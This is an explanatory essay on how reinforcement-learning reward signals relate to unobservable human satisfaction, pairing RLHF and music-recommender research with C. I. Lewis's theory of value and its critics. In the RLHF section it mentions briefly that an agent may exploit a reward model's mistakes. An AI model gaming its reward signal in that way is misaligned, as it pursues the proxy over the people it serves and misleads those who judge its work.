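# What a reward signal should track when satisfaction cannot be observed

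## Reward signals, and why satisfaction is hidden from the designer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error rather than from examples of correct actions. In each situation, or state, the agent takes an action and then receives a number called the reward signal. Training uses this number to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that actions with high rewards become more frequent.

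For a board game, the designer can write the reward signal in one line, giving 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. But many learning systems serve people, and their designers want the reward to rise when someone is satisfied and fall when they are not. No sensor measures satisfaction directly. A service that picks songs can log that a song played to its end, but not whether the listener enjoyed it.

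### Reward, value and the temporal-difference update

An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly, because good outcomes often lie several steps away. Most methods therefore also estimate a value function, V(s), which is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which isn't rewarding in itself but has a high expected value because it leads to drinking coffee, which is. "Value" in this technical sense is only a forecast of reward, so it doesn't establish whether the coffee benefits anyone.

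One way to obtain such forecasts is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by the prediction that comes after it. Haas borrows an example from Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday at 60%. There is no need to wait for Saturday: Monday's estimate was probably too high, and the forecaster can lower it at once. As a formula:

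V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, and r the reward it received on the way. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the prediction error, usually written δ.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, for which r = 1. Suppose the mouse expects nothing at first, so V(sound) = 0, and nothing more follows the cheese, so V(cheese) = 0. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(sound) rises to 0.5. On the next trial the error is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.75, then to 0.875, approaching 1. De Font-Reaulx leaves out α and γ, which amounts to setting both to 1, so the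 mouse in the paper learns everything in a single trial. Once the sound fully predicts the cheese, the cheese causes no further learning. If the experimenter then withholds the cheese, the error is −1 and V(sound) falls by half. If instead a light regularly comes on before the fully predictive sound, the light also acquires value, even though it brings no reward itself. Its first update is 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45.

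The designer's choice of r determines what the agent learns to seek. If an engineer set r = 1 for an electric shock, the arithmetic would be the same, and a simulated mouse would learn to seek shocks. Under standard conditions, the rule converges on a correct forecast of whatever reward the designer has chosen, so better learning does not fix a badly chosen reward. In machine learning, as Haas puts it, the reward is the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve.

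### Learning the reward from people

Often the designer cannot write the reward signal by hand, because nobody knows how to put "a helpful answer" or "a good evening's music" into a formula. Reward learning estimates the reward from people's ratings, choices or behaviour. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its usual form. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the scores account for the choices:

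P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If answer A scores one point higher than the other, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The scores then serve as the agent's reward signal, along with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour, because without the penalty the agent may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

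Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from other data. They also note that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predicted choices the same. This is a serious gap for measuring satisfaction, because a listener who prefers one song to another may love both or be bored by both, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

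*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward in such systems as coming from human judgment or from a learned proxy of human preference, a proxy being an observable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Outside language, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour in 2017 to train reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model by training the policy on the comparisons themselves, but it still relies on people's choices. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code, but nobody has a program that checks whether a song gave pleasure.

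### A music service

Take a service that chooses songs for a listener. The designer is the team that picks the reward signal, the agent is the program that picks the songs, and the listener is the beneficiary, the person whose satisfaction is at stake. The state is the session so far, plus circumstances such as the time of day. The action is the next song. Suppose the designer sets the reward signal to 1 if the song plays to the end and 0 if the listener skips it.

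In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for Spotify against a simulated listener. The agent picks one song at a time, because a 30-song playlist drawn from 1,000 candidates has about 10^89 possibilities, far too many to search. After each pick, the simulation predicts whether a real listener would finish the song, skip it, or stay past a set number of seconds, and the reward is based on those predictions. In live tests, the agent did better than the baseline methods on what the researchers call user satisfaction metrics. That name overstates what the metrics measure, since a listener who has left the room is still recorded as finishing every song.

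Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MuChator* that on Douyin Music, one of China's largest music platforms, over 90% of listening time happens with the app in the background. A song that ends without a skip may therefore have delighted the listener, or the listener may not have been paying attention. Their system lets listeners ask for music in ordinary words, and is trained using reward models that score how well a song fits the request and the listener's tastes. This gives the designer more evidence about satisfaction, but the added evidence is still only what listeners say and do.

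An older system, *DJ-MC* (2014), assumes that each listener has their own reward function, which is unknown at the outset. The agent's main job is to learn it within a single session of 25 to 50 songs. This reward is a property of the listener, unlike a completion metric, which the service computes from its logs.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected sum of a received number captures all that we mean by goals and purposes. It identifies the conditions preferences must meet for this to hold, first when the goals are the agent's own and then when they belong to a separate designer with their own stream of observations. The music service adds a third party, the listener, whose enjoyment appears in neither the agent's observations nor the designer's. A designer can therefore want the listener to be happy,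 and satisfy every condition of rational preference, but still have nothing from which to compute the reward.

### Felt, desired and reported satisfaction

"She was satisfied" can mean that the listener had an experience she found good (felt satisfaction), that something she wanted came about, whether or not she felt or knew it (desire satisfaction), or that she said she was satisfied, in a rating or questionnaire (reported satisfaction). Here, "satisfaction" without a qualifier means felt satisfaction.

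The three usually occur together, so they are easy to treat as one. But suppose a listener wants to hear only human performers, and she loves a track that, unknown to her, a machine composed and performed. She really enjoys it, though her desire is unfulfilled. Suppose she also wants her brother's band to find an audience. If the service recommends the band to thousands of strangers and she never hears about it, that desire is fulfilled without her feeling anything.

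Felt and reported satisfaction can also differ in more worrying ways. LUCID, a Toronto company, runs a music platform that serves, among others, older adults with dementia. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) stresses that some of these listeners cannot reliably skip a song or report distress, so their distress can go unreported. A more trivial example is people pressing "like" because the friend who chose the song is watching.

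A person can sincerely report that her desire was satisfied when it was not. If asked whether the service has respected her wish for human performers, the first listener will say yes and be wrong. Her mistake is about the recording, which someone else could check. A mistake about her own enjoyment would be stranger, and nobody could check it against a recording.

Her choices are also distinct from her satisfaction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the preferences that behaviour reveals from what a person would want if rational and informed, and both of these from the person's well-being. Gabriel considers revealed preferences at best a very weak proxy for happiness, because people choose out of ignorance or addiction, and those who have had little may lower their desires to match. A song choice can therefore be good evidence of either desire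 or felt satisfaction and poor evidence of the other.

### Why the designer cannot see it

Sometimes satisfaction is hidden only because the designer measures it for so few people. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks some viewers whether a video satisfied them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of views, because it interrupts people, and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. So fewer than one view in ten thousand gets a questionnaire response. For the rest, the platform has signals such as clicks and watch time.

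Even if the designer asked every user, a second difficulty would remain, because the designer knows satisfaction only through what users report. LUCID asks its users how pleasant and how aroused they feel before and after a session. The dataset of Chan and colleagues holds 57,822 song plays and 5,319 end-of-session reports, about one report for every eleven plays. If every play came with a report, the designer still could not tell from the answers which listeners had misjudged the scale or answered to please.

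Other outcomes are known only later. For podcasts, Spotify cares about how much a listener engages with a show over the 60 days after a recommendation, and a new show has no such history. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts the 60-day figure from the first days of listening, estimates the uncertainty of that forecast, and revises it as more days come in. In a live test, the recommender did better with this approach than without it, and the approach is now a core part of Spotify's recommender. The 60-day figure is itself a measure of engagement, so forecasting it addresses the delay but not the gap between engagement and enjoyment. Felt satisfaction can also come late, since no one can tell on the first evening whether a difficult album will grow on a listener.

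Finally, satisfaction may be private in principle. On this view, nobody can observe another person's experience. Even a brain scanner would provide only another outward sign, which someone would have to calibrate against what people say they feel. The view is contested, but if it is true, it applies to every listener on every platform.

Better instruments would eliminate the scarcity of measurements, because a cheap measurement that interrupts nobody could cover every play. They can only reduce the problem of delay, because no instrument can measure an outcome before it happens, though a forecast can stand in until then. A bodily measure might also detect distress in a listener who cannot speak, which would be very valuable. But it could replace the listener's report only if satisfaction is private because of the limits of present technology, since no instrument could measure something that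 is private in principle.

When measurements are scarce or delayed, the designer eventually has some to test the proxy against, but a designer who has only reports can test one proxy only against another. Much of the engineering literature works on the first situation and describes its results in language that belongs to the second. For example, Li and colleagues write of "true user satisfaction" when they mean answers to a questionnaire.

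Anyone who sets the reward therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the reward signal is the goal itself (the constitutive reading) or a proxy that gives evidence about the real goal, which is hidden (the evidential reading). The second is whether the signal should track an estimate of the listener's satisfaction, its causes (such as music that suits her), or its signs (such as a finished song).

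## Intrinsic, inherent and instrumental value, and the value of a sign

Satisfaction, its causes and its signs are all good, but for different reasons. Philosophers call a thing intrinsically valuable if it is good for its own sake, and extrinsically valuable if it is good because of its relation to something else that is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. Perhaps it is good because they then have what they need, and perhaps that is good because it gives them pleasure. We can then ask why pleasure is good. Eventually the only answer left is that something simply is good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

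Philosophers disagree about where the questions stop. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1883–1964) held that they always stop at an experience. His scheme therefore suits a designer who wants a listener to enjoy her music, but it is also awkward because it places all intrinsic value in experiences, which the designer cannot observe.

### Lewis's classification

Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that only the goodness a person feels in an experience is good for its own sake. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007) explains, that no object has intrinsic value. An object's value is its potential to lead to good experiences. An object has inherent value if people can find that goodness in the presence of the object itself, as they can by looking at a painting. Its value is instrumental if they find the goodness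 only in the presence of something else that the object helps to bring about, as with the van that delivers the painting. Both kinds of value are extrinsic, because both depend on the goodness of somebody's experience.

Lewis thought the word "pleasure" was too narrow to cover all the goodness people feel in experience. A lament, for example, can be very good to hear without being pleasant. *Value and Valuation*, an encyclopedia article, places Lewis among the "quasi-hedonistic" philosophers, who replace the hedonists' pleasure with something like happiness or satisfaction. His own term, "satisfactoriness", is very close to felt satisfaction.

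The article also credits Lewis with distinguishing five kinds of value, and links them in one example. A stick of wood has utility because it is useful for making a violin. The violin has instrumental value as a means to good music. The music has inherent value if people enjoy hearing it, and the experience of hearing it has intrinsic value if they enjoy it for its own sake. That experience can also have contributory value as part of a good evening.

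Utility differs from instrumental value because something can be useful for a worthless purpose. Suppose the music app starts each new song so quickly that the listener rarely gets around to stopping it. This feature is useful for raising the number of finished songs. It has instrumental value only if finishing the songs leads to something good, and a rise in the number doesn't prove that it does.

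Contributory value is hard to calculate by adding up the values of parts. Jeremy Bentham had hoped to calculate the value of an experience from its separate pleasures and pains. Lewis objected that hearing a symphony is worth more than the sum of hearing its movements one by one, because the listener hears the symphony as a whole that unfolds in time. G. E. Moore had stated the same idea as a general principle in 1903, and C. D. Broad later gave the example of two tunes that are each pleasing alone but make a cacophony together. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a sum of rewards. Its designer can still account for Lewis's objection by including the songs already played in the state and making the reward for each new song depend on them. But a reward of 1 for every finished song gives an evening of 20 finished songs the same score in any order, including orders that would ruin the evening.

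### Three kinds of value judgment

Lewis also asked how anyone could know that something is good. Some contemporary logical positivists held that statements of value express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Lewis thought such statements were as open to evidence as other claims about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)* describes how he divided statements of value into three kinds according to what could verify them.

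An expressive judgment puts into words what someone feels now, as when the listener says in the middle of a song, "This feels good." It makes no prediction, so there is nothing to test. On Lewis's view, it can be false only if she is lying.

A terminating judgment is a prediction that a single action can confirm or refute, such as "If I play this song now, it will feel good." Acting on it can fail in two ways. The song may not play, or it may play and the listener may not enjoy it. A music service would detect the first failure immediately from its logs, but might never detect the second.

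"This is a good song" is a non-terminating judgment. It ascribes a lasting power to the song, which could be tested without end, on other evenings, in other moods or with other listeners. Each good hearing makes the judgment more probable, and enough of them may make it certain for practical purposes, but no number can prove it conclusively. If one person calls a song good and another doesn't, they don't contradict each other, because each may have different listeners or circumstances in mind. For Lewis, a song that pleases only one person does have the power to please her, but that gives no reason to expect it to please anyone else.

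The certainty that Lewis grants to expressive judgments covers very little, because he held that people can be wrong when they compare or remember experiences. So "This feels good" cannot be mistaken, but "I liked this more than yesterday's song" can, and so can a rating of four stars out of five if the listener means it as a comparison with other songs. Reward learning relies heavily on such comparisons, and even an honest listener could get them wrong.

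Judgments about long stretches of experience are even less secure, because the person judging never has the whole stretch before her at once. This creates a difficulty for Lewis's theory, in which people feel intrinsic value directly, but the ultimate good is a life that someone finds good "in the living of it". Carter, in *C. I. Lewis and the immediacy of intrinsic value*, objects that finding a life good in this way seems more like reflection or imagination than like seeing that something is yellow. A person looking back may value her life differently from how she felt about it at the time. The objection has little force against a claim about one chorus of a song, but much more against a claim about a year of listening, because the listener's verdict in December may conflict with what she felt on most of the days.

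In Lewis's description, the person who tests a terminating judgment acts and then has the resulting experience. In the music service, the agent acts but the listener has the experience, so the agent never has the experience that would test its prediction.

### The value of a sign

None of Lewis's five kinds covers a thing that is good only as evidence. Its value as a sign that something good is present is called signatory value. Suppose a medical test indicates that a patient is in good health. It seems right to call the result itself good, but it isn't a means to health, since the patient would be just as healthy if the laboratory had lost the sample. Many philosophers write as though all extrinsic value were instrumental, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mistake, citing Ben Bradley (1998).

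The parts of the music service can now take their places.

| Part of the service | Kind of value | The good on which its value depends |
|---|---|---|
| The experience of hearing a song, when the listener finds it good | Intrinsic | None beyond the experience itself |
| The song | Inherent | The experience of hearing it |
| The loudspeaker | Instrumental | The experience of hearing the song it plays |
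| The experience of one song within an evening | Contributory | The evening as a whole |
| A click on "replay" | Signatory | The enjoyment that prompted the click |

These labels describe relations, so one thing can have several. If the owner of the loudspeaker likes to look at its walnut cabinet, the loudspeaker has inherent value as well. The replay click is a sign of the hearing that just ended and a cause of the next one, so it has signatory value with respect to the first and may have instrumental value with respect to the second. If the service pressed "replay" for the listener, it could cause another good hearing, but it could not improve the previous one. If a toddler pressed the button, the click would not be a sign of anything that matters to the listener.

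Unlike signatory value, inherent value doesn't require anything good to have happened yet. A painting that nobody ever appreciates can still have inherent value, because someone's appreciation of it would be good. The same is true of a wonderful song that has sat in the catalogue for ten years without being played. Even mere opportunity has a kind of value. Lending a struggling artist a house for a year may be good because of the masterpieces it makes possible, even if the artist wastes the year. A recommendation that the listener ignores may be good in the same way.

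Philosophers also disagree about when a means counts as good. A loudspeaker might delight its owner but wake the baby next door. Some would call it instrumentally good because of the music and instrumentally bad because it wakes the baby. Others would call it good only if its effects are good on balance. Still others count what a thing prevents, since an aspirin that ends a headache seems good even if it causes no pleasure. Two designers could therefore agree on all the facts and still score the loudspeaker differently.

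Whichever view is right, extrinsic value adds nothing to the total amount of good in the world. If the loudspeaker is good because of the song, and the song is good because of the hearing, then only the hearing adds to the total. A designer who gave separate points for a clear loudspeaker, a fine song and an enjoyable hearing would count one good three times. The same error can occur with parts and wholes. Suppose three independent experiences are worth 10, 20 and 30, and suppose, against Lewis, that values add. The total is 60, but someone who also adds the value of each pair (30, 40 and 50) gets 180.

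### The same words in other hands

The word "inherent" is misleading, because it suggests a value that a thing has by itself, and Lewis meant a value that depends on somebody's experience, like the value of the song. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), used the term in almost the opposite sense. For Regan, inherent value belongs to individuals who are "subjects of a life", with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own, so the song's listener has it, and so does a dog. It doesn't depend on how good their experiences are or how useful they are to others, and all who have it have it equally.

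"Intrinsic" is ambiguous too. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) separates two distinctions that philosophers had treated as one. The first is between final goods, which are ends, and instrumental goods, which are means. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from another source. A thing can therefore be good as an end even if its value comes from something else. Korsgaard's examples include mink coats and beautifully enamelled frying pans, which people may choose partly for their own sakes, but only because they are also useful.

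Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, takes the first contrast to be between ways people value things and the second to be between ways things have value, and finds a gap in each. A man who values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor simply for its effects, so Korsgaard's "end" and "means" both fail to describe his attitude. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew about it, so instrumental value can't just be a way of valuing things. Both corrections matter to a service that learns from behaviour. A listener may keep replaying a mediocre song because it was the first dance at her wedding, while another song in the catalogue would do her a lot of good if she ever found it.

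In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that some final value is extrinsic, but they reject one of her arguments for it. Korsgaard reasons that a thing can owe its value as an end to someone's interest in it, which lies outside the thing. They reply that this confuses what confers the value with the features for which the thing has it. In chess, human conventions make a move legal, but whether a particular move is legal depends on the position on the board. Similarly, a listener's love for a song might confer value on it, while the features she loves it for are all in the music.

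Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give two other examples that avoid the confusion. Princess Diana's dress is valuable because it belonged to Diana, and a wilderness, an example they borrow from the philosopher John O'Neill, is valuable because no human has touched it. The value is extrinsic in both cases because it depends on how the dress and the wilderness relate to other things. Yet admirers of the dress don't merely find it useful for some purpose, so its value seems to be final.

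Despite these arguments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the older custom of using "intrinsic" to mean "for its own sake", whatever the source of the value. Thomas Hurka's *value theory* (2014) also allows intrinsic goodness to depend on a thing's relations. It adds that the choice of definition has no substantive consequences, because any claim that uses one definition can be translated into the other. Lewis's usage fits the older custom, but restating it in Korsgaard's vocabulary would not remove the disagreement about the dress, because Lewis denies that any object is good for its own sake.

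### Whether only experience is good for its own sake

On Lewis's account, the dress has inherent value because someone who looks at it and knows whose it was may find the experience good, and she finds that goodness in the presence of the dress itself. This explains why people feel that the dress is more than a tool, without attributing intrinsic value to it. The account works just as well for songs, which people also tend to call good in themselves.

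It works less well for the wilderness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say the wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. A painting in a locked room still has the potential to give someone a good experience, but a place nobody could ever reach can't give anyone a good experience in its presence. Lewis could reply that people enjoy knowing the place exists. Critics will answer that people enjoy knowing this because they already think the place is valuable.

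Other philosophers don't confine value to experience but still deny that the dress has final value. W. D. Ross held that only facts can be good for their own sake, so any intrinsic value would belong to a fact, such as the fact that the dress exists, rather than to the dress itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen respond that this reverses the order of explanation, because if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They add that people respond to value in many ways, trying to bring facts about but cherishing and protecting things. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that such objects cannot have final value at all, and complains that many philosophers now just mention these famous examples as though that settled the question.

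Much of this dispute need not concern a music service. The Stanford article distinguishes what is morally good from what is good for a particular person. A villain's health is good for the villain, even if the world would be better without it. People can treasure the wilderness without claiming that it is good for anyone. A designer who wants to benefit a listener faces the narrower question of whether anything besides the listener's experience is good for the listener.

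Moore's best-known argument against hedonism is that if pleasure were the only intrinsic good, a world with nothing but pleasure would be better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Moore thought this absurd. The argument is weaker against Lewis than against Bentham, because Lewis counts felt goodness of every kind, including that of love and the enjoyment of beauty, and does not work out the worth of a life by adding up its pleasures. Knowledge is harder for Lewis to account for, since knowing something is more than feeling that one knows it.

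The listener who wants only human performers, and unknowingly loves a machine's track, provides a cleaner test than Moore's two worlds. Suppose a second listener has the same wish and gets the same enjoyment from an identical-sounding track that a person recorded. Lewis has to say that the two experiences have the same intrinsic value. A critic will say that things went better for the second listener, because she got what she wanted. A defender of Lewis can ask what good this did her, given that she could not feel the difference. But that question assumes that a good has to be something she could feel, which the critic denies, so the example clarifies the disagreement without resolving it.

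Hurka grants that a theory should unify its values where it can, other things being equal, but he sees no persuasive reason to prefer theories with only a few goods. His view counts against favouring Lewis's theory for its simplicity. The same applies to the equally simple theory in Sprigge (2000), on which other things are valuable only as means to promoting pleasure or preventing pain. If knowledge or achievement really does seem good for its own sake, defenders of a theory that leaves it out need to explain why, and the theory's simplicity is not enough of an explanation.

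Some critics object that Lewis counts too much as good. A listener might, for example, delight in a recording of someone's humiliation. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano condemned malicious pleasure even though he held that pleasure as such is good. Immanuel Kant, as Korsgaard and Langton read him, thought that happiness is good only when a good will accompanies it. Lewis's answer depends on separating the good from the right. Experience can establish that something feels good, but Lewis concluded the 1946 book by saying that empirical facts alone never determine what is right or just. A service could therefore admit that the listener's delight is good as she feels it and still refuse to play the recording.

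Philosophers who think there are many intrinsic goods usually include felt satisfaction among them. William Frankena's list, one of the longest proposed, has "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds" alongside truth, friendship, freedom and much else. If they are right and Lewis is wrong, a designer who aims only at felt satisfaction will usually be aiming at something good, but will miss other things that matter to the listener, perhaps including whether the voice she loves belongs to a person.

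## Does the distinction hold when nobody but the beneficiary can observe the satisfaction?

Lewis placed intrinsic value in the listener's experience and inherent value in the song. The designer of a music service can study the song and log everything the listener does with it, but never has the experience. This makes it tempting to conclude that a designer has no use for the concept of intrinsic value:

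1. A designer can use a distinction only if some evidence could bear on it.
2. All the designer's evidence concerns objects and behaviour, such as songs, skips and ratings.
3. So, for the designer, "intrinsic value" does no work that "inherent value" doesn't already do. "She loved hearing it" comes to the same thing as "It is a good song for her."

The conclusion is doubtful even if both premises are true. *C.I. Lewis and the outlines of aesthetic experience* notes that Lewis's inherent value is only a power to occasion intrinsically valued experiences. A designer who can have no evidence about those experiences therefore can have no evidence that a song has the power to produce them. The premises cast equal doubt on both concepts, and leave only the song's power to produce clicks and finished plays. Someone who accepts the argument should stop talking about good songs as well as good experiences.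 That position is consistent, but it is much more drastic than dropping one distinction, because the designer could no longer explain why anyone should want listeners to finish the songs.

Saying that the distinction "holds" may also mean that the two values differ in fact, so that a song can have inherent value while a particular hearing of it has no intrinsic value, that the designer can tell the two apart, or that the difference should change the design. A difference may rightly change a decision even if nobody can detect it. For example, a doctor who can't tell which of two patients is allergic to penicillin can prescribe something else for both. Conversely, a designer may know that two listeners feel differently about a song and still have good reason to play it to both.

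### Beardsley on values nobody could know

In 1965, the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended an argument similar to the collapse argument. He held that all value is extrinsic and that the concept of intrinsic value is "inapplicable". He argued that even if something had intrinsic value, nobody could know it, so it could play no role in reasoning about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this goes too far, because a thing may have intrinsic value whether or not anyone can know it. This reply supports the claim that the two values differ in fact, but it gives little help to a designer who wants to use the difference, and Beardsley's complaint was partly about whether anyone could use it.

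Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, examines the argument, which Beardsley wanted to defeat, that useful things can derive value from one another only if something is valuable in itself. Beardsley also considered the claim that nobody could know that anything is good as a means without knowing that something is good in itself, and he offered good health as a counterexample. People learn that health is good as a means by noticing that it doesn't interfere with their pursuits, and that ill health creates problems and makes them harder to solve. They don't have to identify anything that is good in itself.

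Conee agrees that people can learn all this without evidence about intrinsic goods. But they have learned only that health usually helps people get the things they seek, whether or not those things are worth having. To know that health leads to something good, they would also need evidence that pursuing their projects freely is good or leads to something good. Without that evidence, they have established only what Lewis calls the utility of health, just as a service can establish from its logs only that a song is useful for keeping a session going.

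The philosopher Paul Taylor imagined a world in which everything good is good only as a means to something else or as a part of it, without end. Its "practical people" would know how to get things done but would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Conee objects that the inhabitants might judge things to be good that are not. Still, Conee doesn't think all usefulness depends on intrinsic goodness. An inoculation against a dreadful disease is useful even where nothing good ever happens, because it prevents something bad. By the same reasoning, a service could do some good just by sparing a listener songs that distress her. The designer would still have the problem of observing this benefit, because the listener's distress is as private as her enjoyment.

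### Evidence about another person's enjoyment

The premise that all the designer's evidence concerns objects and behaviour is ambiguous. It is true if it means that the designer observes nothing else, but it needs an argument if it means that these observations have no bearing on anything else. Geologists observe only rocks that exist now, and from these they learn about volcanoes that went extinct millions of years ago.

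Lewis accepted that nobody can directly verify whether other people have experiences or what those experiences are like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought empathy lets us imagine another person's experience in terms of our own, rather than only how that person looks and behaves. Induction could then indirectly support the supposition that a consciousness like ours accompanies a body like ours. Lewis gave no details of this induction, and the most obvious version is weak because designers can directly compare behaviour with feeling only in their own case. That inference weakens the less the listener resembles the designer, as when a healthy engineer tries to judge what someone with advanced dementia feels. But the collapse argument works only if the evidence has no bearing at all on the listener's experience, and even weak evidence has some.

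Empathy also has a practical weakness, which Sprigge describes in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* People can say that someone is suffering, and expect the appropriate behaviour, without really taking in the suffering. Sprigge quotes the American philosopher Josiah Royce, who accused his readers of turning their neighbour into a "ghost" whose pain seems easier to bear than their own. Sprigge nonetheless holds that whether a particular person is enjoying something now is an objective fact, because it is true or false whatever anyone else thinks. A designer could predict every skip correctly and still give that fact hardly any thought.

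W. V. Quine, who studied under Lewis at Harvard, had a stricter view of evidence. Alican explains in *Quine on Ethics* that observation, in Quine's sense, depends on stimulation that people share or can access publicly, and that leads them to wide agreement. The philosopher Morton White proposed that feelings could do for ethics what sensory data do for science. Alican replies that feelings fail at least the requirement of public access. By this standard, the designer can treat the listener's saying "I enjoyed that" as data, but not the enjoyment itself.

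Quine's own theory of testing shows why this doesn't rule out evidence about enjoyment. Quine held that experience tests statements in groups. We can't predict anything from "She enjoys this song" alone. If we add that she is in the room, is paying attention, can reach the skip button and has no other reason to stop the music, we can predict that she will let the song play. If she skips it, at least one of these statements is false. The skip doesn't show which, but if her phone rang at that moment, the designer has a good reason to blame the interruption and not the song. Whether enough data of this kind would ever settle the matter is a separate, mathematical question.

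Another of Quine's objections is more troubling for designers. In an essay first published in 1978, he argued that "pleases" and "feels good" don't support inferences from one case to another the way "copper" and "green" do. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next probably will too, but what people find valuable varies too much, both between people and within one person, and has no fixed limits. Lewis had rejected any such view three decades earlier. He thought it led to the absurd conclusion that nobody could ever have good grounds for acting to improve their own life or anyone else's.

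Lewis's answer shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't explain why such inductions work. Sometimes they plainly do, as when someone who has enjoyed coffee every morning for years has good reason to expect to enjoy it tomorrow. Quine's objection is strongest against broad inferences, such as from one listener to all listeners, and weaker against inferences about the same listener hearing similar songs on similar evenings.

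The objection is a bigger problem for inherent value than for intrinsic value. That a song felt good to someone last night is a fact about a single hearing, and it doesn't depend on any generalisation. Calling it a good song makes a claim about other hearings, which is where Quine thought induction would fail. If Quine is right, the designer should be less confident about inherent value, the concept the designer should keep according to the collapse argument.

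### Songs without enjoyment, and enjoyment without songs

Lewis held that statements about physical objects imply predictions about experience. For example, if there is a doorknob in front of someone, and she seems to see it and reaches for it, she will in all likelihood feel something hard and round. Roderick Chisholm, another of Lewis's students, objected in 1948 that the doorknob's existence does not imply this prediction. If her fingertips have permanently lost all feeling, she will feel nothing when she reaches for the doorknob, even though it is still there. If its existence implied the prediction, a further fact about her fingers could not make the prediction false.

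Chisholm's example is about perception, and the following adaptation to value is not his. A listener with anhedonia, the loss of the capacity for pleasure, hears a wonderful song. She hears every note and remembers that she used to love the song, but it no longer feels good to her. The recording hasn't changed and it still delights other people, so it still has inherent value. Her hearing of it has no intrinsic value, so the two values differ in fact.

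Lewis replied to Chisholm that an outcome can be probable given some facts and improbable given those facts plus another. The same reply works here. Suppose a song pleases 72 of every 100 listeners, and 10 of the 100 have lost the capacity for pleasure. The chance that a listener enjoys the song is 72% if the designer knows nothing more about them, which is consistent with a chance of zero if the designer knows they have lost that capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the reply saves Lewis's wider theory, because his predictions now seem to depend on a background assumption that conditions are normal.

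That assumption affects how a service should score songs. The song pleases 72 of the 90 listeners who can feel pleasure, or 80%. If a second song pleases 75% of such listeners and has never reached anyone else, an overall average would rank it above the first, by 75% to 72%, even if the service knew who had enjoyed what. Yet the first song is the better choice for a listener who can enjoy music, when the service knows nothing else about them.

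A great painting that hangs unseen in a vault also has inherent value without producing any good experience. G. E. Moore went further and asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or could ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. If he is right, beauty is good even apart from any possible experience, and Lewis's theory is wrong.

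Conee answers on behalf of hedonists, and Lewis could use much of the answer too. First, it would be fairer to compare the beautiful world with a neutral one, because ugliness may have a disvalue of its own. Second, we enjoy contemplating the beautiful world while we judge it. Conee's analogy is a world without conscious life in which randomly moving atoms reproduce the sights and sounds of someone telling a very funny story. On reflection, the performance does no good with nobody to amuse, though it is hard not to like this world better than an empty void. Sprigge thinks that Moore was really imagining a beautiful world along with a consciousness that enjoyed it. These explanations weaken Moore's example without refuting it, since a pleasant thought may still be true. Conee claims only that Moore's defenders need to say more.

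The painting in the vault is the easiest case for the designer. If a song has never been played on the service, the designer can tell from the logs that nobody has enjoyed hearing it there. Behavioural evidence can therefore establish that an experience is absent, even if it can't establish what an experience is like.

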